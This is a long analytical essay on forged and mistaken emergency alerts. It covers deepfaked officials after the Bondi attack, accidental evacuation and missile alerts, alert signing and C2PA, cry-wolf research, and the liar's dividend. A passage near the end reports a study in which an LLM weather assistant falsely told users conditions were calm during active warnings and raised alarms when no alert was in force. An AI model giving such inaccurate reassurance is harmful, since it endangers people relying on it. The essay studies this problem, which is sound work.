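The simplest forgery is an official-looking document, and nobody needs AI to make one. In 2020, a letter supposedly from the office of Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, appeared on social media, announcing the end of the statewide mask mandate. The Jackson Free Press reported that the state's emergency management agency called it a fake. Another forged letter, in the name of Alabama's governor, announced a ban on a kind of camera that hunters use. It had a fake signature and a list of penalties for repeat offenders, but Collins made fun of its grammar in *A Scammer Forged a Letter from Alabama’s Governor*.

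In December 2026, Mississippi's Department of Public Safety warned about an AI-generated post made to look like a safety advisory from the governor, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026). Someone had already forged a letter from the same governor's office six years earlier, so AI probably made such forgeries faster and more polished more than it made them newly possible. The false advisory appeared after weeks of online rumours about a coming national catastrophe, which Raw Story's *'Secret emergency' doomsday rumors send Trump officials scrambling* (2026) describes, so some readers may have half expected such an advisory.

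A forged text message takes even less work, because a genuine one has no letterhead to copy. Fraudsters texted Mississippians an image with the state logo, a demand for unpaid traffic fines, a payment code to scan and a deadline. A recipient told the Department of Public Safety about the message at about 10:30 one morning, and the department warned the public in a press release at 11, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Half an hour is fast for a government department, but in the river town it would use up a sixth of the time between the alert and the nine o'clock deadline.

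Forged audio and video are newer. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed at least 15 people at a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Within a week, forgers had released videos that falsely showed three senior Australian officials making announcements.

The first video showed Chris Minns, the premier of New South Wales, identifying one attacker as an Indian national. According to *Manipulated video spreads confusion about Bondi Beach gunmen* (Wise, 2025), the forger had laid invented audio over a real press conference, and the clip drew hundreds of thousands of views. Nobody had confirmed the attackers' nationality yet. Indian police later said that the older gunman was an Indian citizen. A forged announcement can contain a true statement, and people who later learn that it was true may wrongly conclude that the video was genuine.

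A second video showed the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, cancelling all Pakistanis' visas with immediate effect (Atkinson, 2025, *AI video falsely links Bondi Beach gunmen to Pakistan*). It was a poor fake. His lips didn't match the words, his speech was stilted, and the footage seemed to come from a 2022 press conference (ARY News, *Australian PM's viral video banning visas for Pakistanis is AI-generated*).

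The third fake, which was much better made, showed Krissy Barrett, commissioner of the Australian Federal Police (AFP), appearing to announce the arrest of four Indian nationals. In *AI used to put words into the mouth of police chief*, Elmas (2025) compared it with real footage of Barrett speaking outside parliament on 18 December. The head movements were almost identical. The forger had replaced the audio, altered her mouth to match and kept the watermark of The Guardian's Australian edition. One post of the 30-second clip got more than 46,000 views, according to DigitEye, an Indian fact-checking site.

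AI made Barrett appear to speak the false announcement, with her own voice and moving lips. Without AI, someone could still have put a false caption under the same footage. The press conference was real, so a viewer who checked whether Barrett had spoken that day would have found that she had. On 20 December, the date of that widely viewed post, the AFP explained in its *AFP statement about fake social media posts* that all of Barrett's statements are on its website, and advised people to rely on official sites.

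Ryan (2026), in *Disaster disinformation is bulldozing the community trust we rely on*, argues that the Barrett video brought disinformation into emergency managers' own field and that they are not ready for it. That seems fair, though none of the three videos asked the public to do anything. They show that a forger can convincingly imitate an official during a crisis, but not whether people would obey an order delivered the same way.

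### Mistaken alerts as tests of obedience

Researchers can't ethically forge an evacuation order to see who leaves, but officials have occasionally sent false orders by accident. These cases show how people respond to a single false order from a genuine source.

| | Connecticut, 2005 | Hawaii, 2018 | Los Angeles County, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Television and radio | Phones, television and radio | Phones |
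| Danger named | None | Ballistic missile | None |
| Place named | The whole state | Hawaii | "Your area" |
| Instruction | Evacuate | Take shelter immediately | Get ready to evacuate |
| Reason to expect danger | None | Recent North Korean missile tests | Large fires already burning |
| Time to official correction | More than an hour | 38 minutes | About 20 minutes |

On 1 February 2005, viewers in Connecticut read that civil authorities had ordered the immediate evacuation of the entire state from 2:10 to 3:10 p.m. A worker had entered the wrong code during a weekly test, according to OODA Loop (2005). Broadcasting equipment generates the alert text automatically from the code. The two times gave the period for which the alert was valid, but to viewers they must have looked like the start and end of an evacuation of 3.5 million people.

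A later study from George Washington University found that 11% of residents received the order while stations were broadcasting it. Of these, 63% were only a little concerned or not concerned at all. The most common response was to change the channel to see whether other stations had the story. Others looked outside or asked neighbours, and about 1% tried to leave the state.

People who stayed gave three main reasons: the message didn't specify a threat, it didn't specify an area smaller than Connecticut, and they saw no sign of an emergency. A good warning includes both the threat and the location. The order came through a real emergency channel, but that didn't make up for how little information it contained.

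The survey covered residents in general, including those who had missed the broadcast, so it was a sensible way to measure how many people obeyed. But the 1% may represent very few respondents. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 110 would have heard the order and one person would make up the 1%, so the true figure could be as high as 4% or 5%. Even 1% would be nearly 4,000 people across the state, enough to cause trouble on one road.

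Connecticut sent another alert by mistake in July 2012, again during a test. It prompted few calls from the public. A state spokesman said instructions would have followed in a real emergency, according to The Day's *Emergency Alert System broadcast sent in error* (2012). People who waited for more information were therefore right to take silence as a sign of a mistake, but a forger could easily send follow-up instructions too.

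Hawaii's false alert was much more believable. At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, it warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter immediately and said it was not a drill. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* reports that most survey respondents looked for confirmation instead of seeking shelter straight away.

In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues examined what people wrote on Twitter that morning. They found 127,125 tweets, removed reposts and read the 14,530 that remained. During the 38 minutes before the official correction, many people tried to work out whether the alert was real. One asked where the news about the missile was. The lack of coverage was useful evidence that the alert was false, because a real missile attack would probably have been on the news.

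In tweets sent after the correction, people complained that they had no idea how to shelter from a missile. Some of those who didn't take shelter may therefore have believed the alert but not known what to do. This makes the low rate of sheltering in Hawaii weak evidence that people realized the alert was a mistake.

Neither study can show what share of Hawaii's residents obeyed. *'Death was not in the agenda for the day'* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. This sample probably overrepresents people who turn to social media for news, one of the behaviours the survey measured. Murthy and colleagues chose tweets by keyword, so some of the writers may have been on the American mainland and in no danger.

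On 9 January 2025, with huge fires burning, Los Angeles County meant to warn people near a new one, the Kenneth Fire, but the warning went to phones throughout the county of nearly 10 million people. A congressional investigation led by Representative Robert Garcia found that county staff had marked the correct area but that the software failed to pass it on to the federal alert system. Some residents got more stray alerts over the next day, which officials linked to fire damage to the phone network.

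Anyone who could smell smoke had good reason to believe a message like this, even though it didn't specify the fire or neighbourhood. But the instruction was only to get ready. Somebody who packed a bag and stayed at home had followed it, so even an exact count of the people who left would not show how many obeyed.

The Los Angeles case shows how a correction could mislead people. The county told people to disregard the warning, which was meant only for the Kenneth Fire. The warning was right for residents near that fire, and any who read only the first few words of the correction could have stayed in danger. Officials in the river town would face the same problem, because if they announce that the south-road text is false, some people may think the whole evacuation is off. "Leave by nine on the north road; ignore any message that gives another road" is safer than "ignore the false alert".

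### How a forgery differs from an accident

In one way, the accidents probably overstate how readily people would obey a forged order. Connecticut and Hawaii sent their false orders through real emergency systems, with the official tone and format. A forger usually has to use an ordinary text message, a social media account or a recording, which should persuade fewer people.

In other ways they understate it. People in Connecticut who changed the channel found ordinary programmes. In Hawaii, people looking for news found none at first, but then Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress, tweeted that the alert was an error. In the University of Georgia's survey, 16% said they had seen and shared her tweet. Milling worked well in both places because nobody was spreading false confirmation, as a forger with synthetic accounts could.

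Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much difference this could make:

$$\text{odds after checking} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots$$

Each *L* is the chance of finding a piece of evidence if the order is genuine, divided by the chance of finding it if the order is forged. Multiplying the *L* values is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the south-road text is genuine. She thinks a neighbour is three times as likely to agree with the text if it is genuine. She also thinks the county's web page is five times as likely to omit the south road if the text is forged, and 50 times as likely to carry an explicit denial.

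| What she finds | Odds that the text is genuine | Chance that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/4 | 20% |
| The county's page doesn't mention the south road | 1/4 × 1/5 | 5% |
| The page doesn't mention it, but three neighbours agree with the text | 1/4 × 1/5 × 27 | 57% |
| Three neighbours agree, but the page rejects the south road | 1/4 × 1/50 × 27 | 12% |

The second row resembles the Connecticut case, where people checked and found nothing to support the order. In the third row, three agreeing neighbours outweigh the county's silence. If one forger runs all three accounts, they are not independent evidence and the 27 is far too high. If she realizes that a forger would have supplied the neighbours anyway, their agreement is no evidence for the order and she is back at 5%. These numbers are invented and people don't do this arithmetic in practice, but the example shows why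 the county should reject a false order explicitly.

A forger can also ask for much less than the Connecticut order, which told people watching television on an ordinary afternoon to leave their state. People who receive the south-road text have already decided to leave, mostly because of the county's real alert. The forger only has to change one detail, so that they turn left instead of right.

The 2018 floods in the Indian state of Kerala suggest that people will act on a false warning when the danger around them is real. Rumours spread on WhatsApp that a dam was about to burst, which was easy to believe with floodwater nearby. According to Ryan, worried householders clogged the roads in an unnecessary evacuation, while false reports of road closures held up rescuers. Ryan doesn't say how many people left, so the case can't be compared with Connecticut's 1%.

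The accidents are therefore fair evidence that almost nobody obeys a vague order when it arrives on a quiet day and every check contradicts it. Nobody has measured how many people would obey a specific forged order that arrives during a real flood with dozens of messages supporting it, and the accidents are a poor guide to that.

### How an authority signs an alert

Emergency systems try to stop forgeries with digital signatures. In the United States, thousands of local, state and federal bodies send alerts through a single gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. An alert about the levee would go through these steps.

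1. Long before the flood, the county signs an agreement with FEMA, and its staff complete training. FEMA then issues a digital certificate, a file that ties the county's identity to a pair of very large numbers called keys. The county keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key.
2. On the evening of the flood, an official enters the danger, the area, the instructions and an expiry time. Software puts these into a standard format, the Common Alerting Protocol.
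3. The software signs the alert with the private key.
4. The gateway checks the signature and the county's permissions.
5. The gateway passes the alert to broadcasters and phone companies.
6. Phone masts in and around the area transmit the alert, and phones display it.

To sign a message *m*, the software first calculates a short fingerprint of it, *H(m)*. Changing even one letter of the message produces a different fingerprint. The software then combines the fingerprint with the private key to make a signature, *s*, and the gateway uses the public key to check it:

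$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m)) \qquad\qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(m), s) = \text{yes or no}$$

If someone changes "north" to "south" after the county has signed, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. Anyone with only the public key can check signatures but can't make them.

The gateway also confirms that the certificate is still valid and that the county is authorized to send this kind of alert to this area, so a county can't order the evacuation of a city on the other side of the country.

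None of these checks establishes whether the alert is true. The employee who sent Hawaii's missile alert was an authorized user of a genuine system, and Murthy and colleagues report that the employee believed the attack was real. A signature also covers what the software sent, which may not be what the official intended. In Los Angeles, the alert came from a county entitled to warn its own residents, and the gateway could not detect that staff had marked a smaller area.

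The phone can do less checking than the gateway. It can recognize that a message arrived through the emergency broadcast channel, ignore duplicates and, on newer models, compare its position with the target area. It doesn't receive the county's signature, so it can't check who wrote the alert and has to rely on the cell tower, the phone company and the gateway. Researchers have shown that weaknesses in the link between the network and the phone could let a false alert through.

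Attacking that link would take special effort, so most forgers would probably send an ordinary text instead. An emergency broadcast takes over the screen and sounds a loud, distinctive tone, while a text arrives among everyday messages. It is harder for residents to learn to trust only broadcasts because many counties also send genuine warnings by ordinary text to people who have signed up. The texts help counties reach more people, but subscribers also learn to accept the format that is easiest to forge.

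Proof of origin doesn't guarantee that people will act, either. In February 1971, the national warning centre in Colorado mistakenly told broadcasters that the United States was under nuclear attack. The message included the correct secret code word, yet almost all the broadcasters ignored it, according to Museum of Hoaxes' *Connecticut Evacuated* (2005). Like people in Hawaii in 2018, they seem to have found a mistake more plausible than an attack.

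### Signatures on social media

Alerts reach far more people once others copy them onto social media, where the gateway has no control. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies, is the main attempt to extend signatures to social media. Software attaches a signed record to an image, video, audio recording or document. The record can show who issued the file, which tools they used and how they edited it. It also includes a fingerprint of the contents, so an app or platform that supports the standard can check whether the file still matches the record.

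If the AFP had signed its footage of Krissy Barrett this way, the forger could not have altered the clip and kept a valid AFP signature. The Guardian's watermark offered no such protection, because it is only a picture that anybody can copy. The forger could still have released the clip unsigned, and few viewers would have noticed, because almost all videos on social media are unsigned. C2PA can help people confirm that something is genuine, but it exposes a fake only if people already expect everything from that source to be signed.

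Signatures also get lost easily. If a resident warns her neighbours by sharing a screenshot of the county's post, the screenshot is a new image with no record of its source, and it looks exactly like a screenshot of a forgery. Many platforms also remove attached data when users upload a file. Developers can add an invisible watermark or keep a database of fingerprints so that software can find the original record again. That helps only if the platform checks for the watermark or fingerprint, and a county alert may be just two lines of text that anyone can retype.

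*AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios* (Oh, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring digital signatures on emergency messages from American federal and state bodies and from operators of critical infrastructure. Platforms would automatically recognize the signatures, put a badge on the messages and move them up the feeds of people in the affected area. This would address both crowding out and forgery. The paper calls the signature an immutable "digital watermark", which overstates the protection, because a signature makes changes detectable but anyone can remove it.

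A bigger weakness is that the system would operate only while a formal declaration of emergency under federal law was in effect. This limit is meant to prevent abuse, but in the river town the whole evacuation takes three hours, and a federal declaration might well come the next morning. People would also see the badge so rarely that they might not know what it meant or notice that a forged message lacked it. Using the badge on routine road-closure and boil-water notices would give them practice.

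### Stolen keys and dishonest officials

Someone who obtains an official's password or private key can send a message without forging anything, because the gateway will accept it as the county's. In 2013, several American television stations had left the factory passwords on their alert equipment, and intruders got in. Viewers in Montana heard an emergency warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Few people can have believed it, but the intruders could have used the same access to send a plausible message about a chemical leak.

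A stolen county certificate works only for that county's area and permitted types of alert, which limits the damage. FEMA can also cancel the certificate once somebody reports the theft. Requiring a second person to log in and approve each alert would stop a thief with only one password, and would have caught some honest mistakes. Murthy and colleagues note that Hawaii had no such rule for missile alerts in 2018. But a small county may have only one person on duty at night, and waiting for a second could delay a real warning for longer than most forgeries would last. A neighbouring county or a state office that is always staffed could provide the second approval.

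Officials might also misuse the channel. A county executive who fears blame for an unnecessary evacuation could send a signed message that the levee is safe. The better the system is at convincing people that a message is official, the more harm such a message would do. Oh and colleagues would therefore give signing powers only to emergency management and public health agencies, not directly to elected officials, and require a public report after each use. These precautions are sensible, though elected officials often appoint the heads of those agencies and can pressure them.

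### Checking in more than one place

Any single channel can fail, so it helps to compare several. Sarah DeYoung, the Hawaii survey's main author, recommends sending official warnings across more platforms than the phone alert system. Several channels protect against forgery only if they can't all fail for the same reason. If one employee runs a county's web page, Facebook page and X account from one laptop with one password, a thief needs to break in only once to control all three.

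A complete public list of official orders is a cheap and underrated defence against forgeries. After the mask-mandate forgery, Mississippi's emergency managers pointed out that all the governor's executive orders are on the Secretary of State's website. The AFP made the same point about Barrett's statements. If a list is always complete, an order's absence from it is strong evidence of forgery. The county could keep a page listing every message it has sent that evening and when. The page would have to update within a minute or two, because a genuine order that was slow to appear would look forged.

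A web page helps only people who think to look for it and can get online. The county can also read the current instructions on local radio, put them in a recorded message on its phone line and have fire engines repeat them over loudspeakers. It can also park a patrol car across the south road, which a synthetic account can't do even if it can imitate anyone in the neighbourhood group. One deputy at that junction would stop drivers who had never seen a correction, including those who still believed the text.

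## Whether false messages reduce trust in genuine warnings

Suppose most people got out of the river town by the north road, and a year later the county sends another evacuation alert. Residents remember the forged text that told them to drive towards the water. Anyone who waits to check whether the new alert is real loses time because of that earlier message.

A resident who has received false messages may distrust one warning system, such as texts in the county's name, but still act on a siren, so the county can reach her another way. She may instead distrust the county itself, whichever channel it uses, in which case someone else has to deliver the warning, such as a weather presenter she likes. Or she may doubt nearly everything she sees online, including a neighbour's real video of water in the street. This general doubt is the hardest to work around because it extends to everything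 she would use to check a warning.

Researchers have studied lost trust in warnings mainly through false alarms. The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency of people who have experienced false alarms to respond less to the next warning. Researchers have not settled whether this effect occurs in practice.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them useful for studying the cry-wolf effect. Forecasters track this share, called the *false-alarm ratio*.

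Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. But casualty records don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it, so something else about those areas could be responsible.

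A survey by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, suggests one way false messages could weaken responses to genuine warnings. People who thought their tornado warning system made many errors had less trust in the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Their distrust was of the issuing agency, and it came from missed tornadoes as well as false alarms. People's impressions of the system's accuracy depended only partly on its actual record.

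For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, soon after one of 17 severe weather events in or near their county, and asked what they had done. Most of these places had false-alarm ratios above 50%, yet about 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual false-alarm ratio did not predict these ratings.

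Where a county's actual false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the link was stronger for taking shelter. People's beliefs about how often false alarms occurred made no clear difference. Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about this result, because only 11% of the households they tried took part, all by landline, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

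It is odd that people would respond to a false-alarm ratio they don't perceive. They may copy neighbours who have stopped going to the basement, or the counties may differ in some way that the survey did not measure.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. They surveyed 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched the answers to each county's false alarm record over five years. Respondents again thought warnings were more accurate than they were, but the actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice more false alarms.

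Lim and colleagues conclude that the worry about complacency may be overblown, but their data may have made an effect hard to find. The average participant's county had a false alarm ratio of about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every recent tornado warning had been a false alarm. Because nearly everyone in the study had heard mostly false alarms, it provides little evidence about what happens when a reliable system, like the river town's before somebody forged a message, starts to go wrong.

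Both surveys also suggest that the county shouldn't judge the damage from a forgery by asking residents how much they trust its warnings. Their answers might not change even if they have become slower to leave, or might change without affecting what they do.

### Experiments with false alarms

Experiments avoid the problem of differences between counties because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. The experiment included 354 students, according to *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2015). Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students had a decision aid that recommended when to salt.

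In one version of the experiment, 29 of the decision aid's 45 recommendations to salt the roads were false alarms (64%). In another, 38 of 56 were (68%). Students who got the nine extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less, though the effect was moderate. Slightly lowering the usual false-alarm rate made no significant difference, and a very low rate also led to poor decisions.

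Even at a false-alarm rate of 68%, the advice to salt was right about one time in three. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above one in five, so the students would still have been better off on average following every recommendation when they began to disregard the advice.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) describes a larger experiment, with 2,000 people in Britain. Before each of ten imaginary seasons, participants saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if that chance was 60% or higher. They then stated how many of their 500 points they would spend on protection. If the season was extreme and they had no protection, they lost all 500.

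For the first nine seasons, one group got accurate forecasts. A second group got forecasts that exaggerated the risk, so about 48% of its seasons brought a false alarm, compared with 13% in the accurate group. A third group got forecasts that often missed extreme seasons. In the tenth season, all three groups got accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared what each group would pay.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
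|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many missed events | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms had a small effect, lowering the average offer after a warning by about 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation. People still offered more when the forecast gave a higher probability, and the probability affected their offers more than the number of false alarms they had seen. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that participants had stopped trusting the warning label but still trusted the probability shown beside it.

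The effect lasted, however. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth about as much as false alarms in the last three. The whole experiment took about ten minutes, so it can't show whether a false alarm still matters a year later. The results suggest that a few accurate warnings may not be enough to restore people's trust.

### Eight sirens in Carnation

Carnation, a Washington State town of just over 2,000 people, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam owned by the city of Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town, and residents would have at most an hour to leave. In July 2020, a siren sounded for more than 40 minutes while a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

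People believed the alarm and tried to leave. Traffic jammed the road west, and a horse trailer blocked the road east. Collienne Becker, a resident, gave up and went home to wait for the water. A passing driver who had seen a Facebook post told her the alarm was false, but she wasn't sure whether to believe him until a sheriff confirmed it.

The system gave seven more false alarms over the next four years. Each time, the mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the evacuation site in the hills to wait for the residents, and found that "nobody's coming up". Becker says she would still panic if the siren sounded, but would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real.

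Nobody surveyed the town before and after, and the mayor could see only one place. Some residents may have gone elsewhere, or may have learned quickly that the siren had malfunctioned again. Even so, trust in Carnation seems to have fallen more than the tornado studies would predict. A tornado warning usually comes with a threatening sky, so residents can see the reason for it even if no tornado arrives. In Carnation, the dam was fine, yet the recording announced a disaster as fact. A forged evacuation order would also leave residents remembering a warning with no real danger behind it, so the false sirens are a closer comparison than a tornado warning that no tornado follows.

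Not everyone became less responsive. The director of Carnation's senior centre says the false alarms left her organization better prepared to evacuate. People in Hawaii also had mixed reactions to the false missile alert of 2018. At least one said he would never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others planned to be better prepared next time.

### Are forgeries like honest mistakes?

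The best argument for expecting forged messages to damage trust less than false alarms do is that a forgery is not evidence of how well the county forecasts floods. A resident who knows that somebody else sent the south-road text has no reason to think less of the county's engineers.

The argument depends on residents knowing that the message was forged. Someone who followed it south, found a deputy blocking the road and never heard why may remember only that the county sent her the wrong way. To her it was an official error, so the research on false alarms applies directly. Trainor and colleagues note that American forecasters had no formal or informal way to tell the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why, so people had to work it out for themselves.

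They also asked respondents to define a false alarm. About 41% described an honest miss, such as a storm that looked likely to produce a tornado and didn't. Another 35% described a warning without just cause, ranging from a spotter's mistake to deliberate lies. Many people therefore already consider bad faith a possible cause of false alarms. The definition respondents gave did not predict whether they took protective action.

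Even a resident who knows about the forgery has good reason to be more careful with texts, because the county's name on a text is now weaker evidence that the county wrote it. The county is as competent as before, so she should trust it as much as ever. In practice, it is hard to distrust the texts without also distrusting the county, particularly if she thinks it should have protected its name better. Forgeries can also outnumber the county's honest errors, because it issues only a few flood warnings a year, while a forger can send false ones every week.

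### How many forgeries it takes

A simple model shows when forgeries would make it sensible to ignore a warning altogether. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a warning, such as a night in a motel and a day's lost wages, and let *L* be the loss that acting avoids if the warning is genuine. If *p* is the chance that a message is genuine, acting is worthwhile when:

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Now suppose residents get *g* genuine warnings and *f* forgeries a year and can't tell them apart. The chance that any one message is genuine is *g*/(*g* + *f*), so acting stays worthwhile as long as:

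$$f < g\left(\frac{L}{C}-1\right)$$

Suppose there are two genuine warnings a year, and ignoring one causes a loss ten times the cost of acting on a message. Acting on every message is then worthwhile only up to a limit of 18 forgeries a year, when one message in ten is genuine.

The limit rises if genuine messages carry a cue that forgeries usually lack, such as the tone of an emergency broadcast. A cue that is *r* times as likely on a genuine message as on a forged one multiplies the right-hand side by *r*. If *r* is 10, the limit rises to 180. The table shows some variations.

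| Situation, with two genuine warnings a year | Forgeries a year at which acting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Loss ten times the cost, no way to tell messages apart | 18 |
| The same, but the message has a cue found on 90% of genuine messages and 9% of forgeries | 180 |
| The same cue exists, but this message lacks it | About 2 |
| No cue, and three in four genuine warnings are false alarms | 3 |
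| The same, but the loss is 100 times the cost | 48 |

The third row shows the risk for counties that use a cue inconsistently. Once residents have learned to expect the broadcast tone, a genuine evacuation order that arrives as an ordinary text looks forged, and two forgeries a year are enough to make ignoring it reasonable. The fourth row shows that forgeries and honest errors add up, so it takes far fewer forgeries to make ignoring warnings reasonable when a system is already wrong most of the time than when it is usually right.

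The students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study stopped following advice that was still worth following, so people may stop responding to warnings while responding is still worthwhile under the model. People also don't know how many alerts are forged. Someone who has read about forged alerts in other states may think their town has had dozens when it has had one.

Another assumption in the model is that obeying a forgery only wastes a trip, whereas the south-road text sends people into danger. If obeying a forgery were as harmful as ignoring a genuine warning, on top of the burden of the trip, people should act on a message only if it were at least 55% likely to be genuine. With two genuine warnings a year, two forgeries would be too many, because only half the messages would be genuine.

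The most important omission is the delay spent checking. The model lets a resident act or ignore the message, but people usually look for confirmation first. If checking always gives the right answer, it saves her *C* whenever the message is forged. When the message is genuine, there is some chance *d* that the delay leaves her too little time to escape. Checking first pays if:

$$(1-p)\,C > p\,d\,L$$

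With two genuine warnings and only one forgery a year, this holds whenever *d* is below 5%. A single forgery can therefore be enough to make checking a warning sensible, whereas it takes 18 to make ignoring it sensible. If 1,000 households each accept a 4% risk of checking for too long, about 40 of them will run out of time on the night the levee fails. A survey would not show that these households had lost trust in the county. Most would truthfully say that they take its warnings seriously and just wanted to be sure.

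### Dismissing true evidence as fake

Forgeries also help people who want to deny something true, a benefit called the liar's dividend. For example, if an engineer photographs water seeping through a levee, the board that neglected the levee can reply that anyone could make such a picture with AI, and residents may believe the board.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories false. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician suggested that nobody can know what is true these days. In another, the politician blamed opponents, to rally supporters.

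When the story was a written report, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with saying nothing, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who read only the story opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable to the politician.

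The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents shortly after the 2022 elections. This result may not last, because the video experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much harder to make. Over those two years, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. As people see more convincing fakes, claims that a real video is fake should become more believable.

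Support for the politician rose, but belief in the scandal did not consistently fall, so the results don't entirely fit the idea that people stop believing true evidence. Calling the story misinformation also worked at least as well as a plain denial, which liars could always make. Some of the gain in support may come from denying an accusation confidently.

General trust in the media did not fall either. This is the best evidence here on whether false claims make people doubt everything, and it suggests that a single false claim does not. It can't rule out a slow change over years of seeing fakes. Schiff and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes may more often leave viewers uncertain than deceive them. Campaigns against misinformation may add to that uncertainty if they teach people to suspect everything.

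A false claim that something is fake can affect what people do as well as what they believe. According to Schiff and colleagues, an unsuccessful military coup in Gabon was spurred in part by an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake. In the river town, someone might write in the neighbourhood group that the county's genuine alert is an AI fake and that everybody should stay at home. The writer wouldn't have to imitate the county, and many readers would be glad to hear that they don't need to leave.

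It is unclear how well false claims of fakery would discredit a genuine evacuation alert. Participants in the experiments gave an opinion about a politician who was no longer active, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. A resident who wrongly dismisses an alert could drown, so she has a strong reason to check it. But evacuation alerts are short texts, and false claims of fakery discredited text more easily than other forms of evidence.

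### Alerts written with AI

Officials also use AI to write to the public, which makes it harder to treat signs of AI as signs of forgery. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made with a chatbot, of where a narrow jet of violent wind might threaten the coast. The manager wanted people in the county to take the risk seriously. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) cites Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, as its source for the graphic.

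A digital signature would have correctly confirmed that this graphic came from the county. Residents who learned of the error would have reason to distrust the county itself, since it had published an invented picture of a real danger. They might also find it harder to reject later forgeries, because an AI-generated look would no longer distinguish a fake from the county's own graphics.

Most emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think many staff use it anyway. They have understandable reasons. Bittle explains that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information they assume people already have. The research on milling found that people spend less time looking for confirmation when alerts are clear and complete, so a well-edited AI draft could make them respond sooner.

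It is harder to say whether residents would respond less if they knew that AI had helped produce an alert. In some persuasion experiments, labelling an argument as AI-generated made it less convincing. Those arguments were about politics, where readers may suspect manipulation. A flood alert that gives a road and a deadline may not lose credibility in the same way. Hiding the use of AI is also risky, because people who discover it after an error may wonder what else a machine wrote. The county could reassure residents by saying that software helps with drafting or translation and that a named official checks every alert before sending it, provided the official really does check.

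AI can also falsely reassure people while a sound official warning is in effect. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested a weather assistant based on Claude with 69 cases built from real American alerts. When the assistant had no access to the alerts, 37.7% of its answers gave the impression that conditions were calm while a warning was active. Telling it to disclose what information it lacked did not lower the rate, which was 44.9% with that instruction. When it had the alerts, it never gave false reassurance.

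The assistant also raised some alarm in 87.5% of the cases where no alert was in force, when it had access to alerts but only neutral instructions. Better instructions reduced this to zero. Fadurudeen also found that such systems can mistake the weather service's test messages for real alerts. One person labelled all the answers, so the exact percentages depend on their judgement. Still, an assistant that raised alarm on most days without an alert would give people far more false alarms than any county does, and some users would blame whoever they think issued the warning.

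### Repairing trust

A prompt retraction limits how many people act on a false message and how long they believe it. In Carnation, the siren was still the loudest source of information after 40 minutes, and at least one resident first learned third-hand that the alarm was false. Someone who first hears from Facebook that an official alarm is false learns to check Facebook next time. During a real flood, people will also be claiming on Facebook that the alert is fake.

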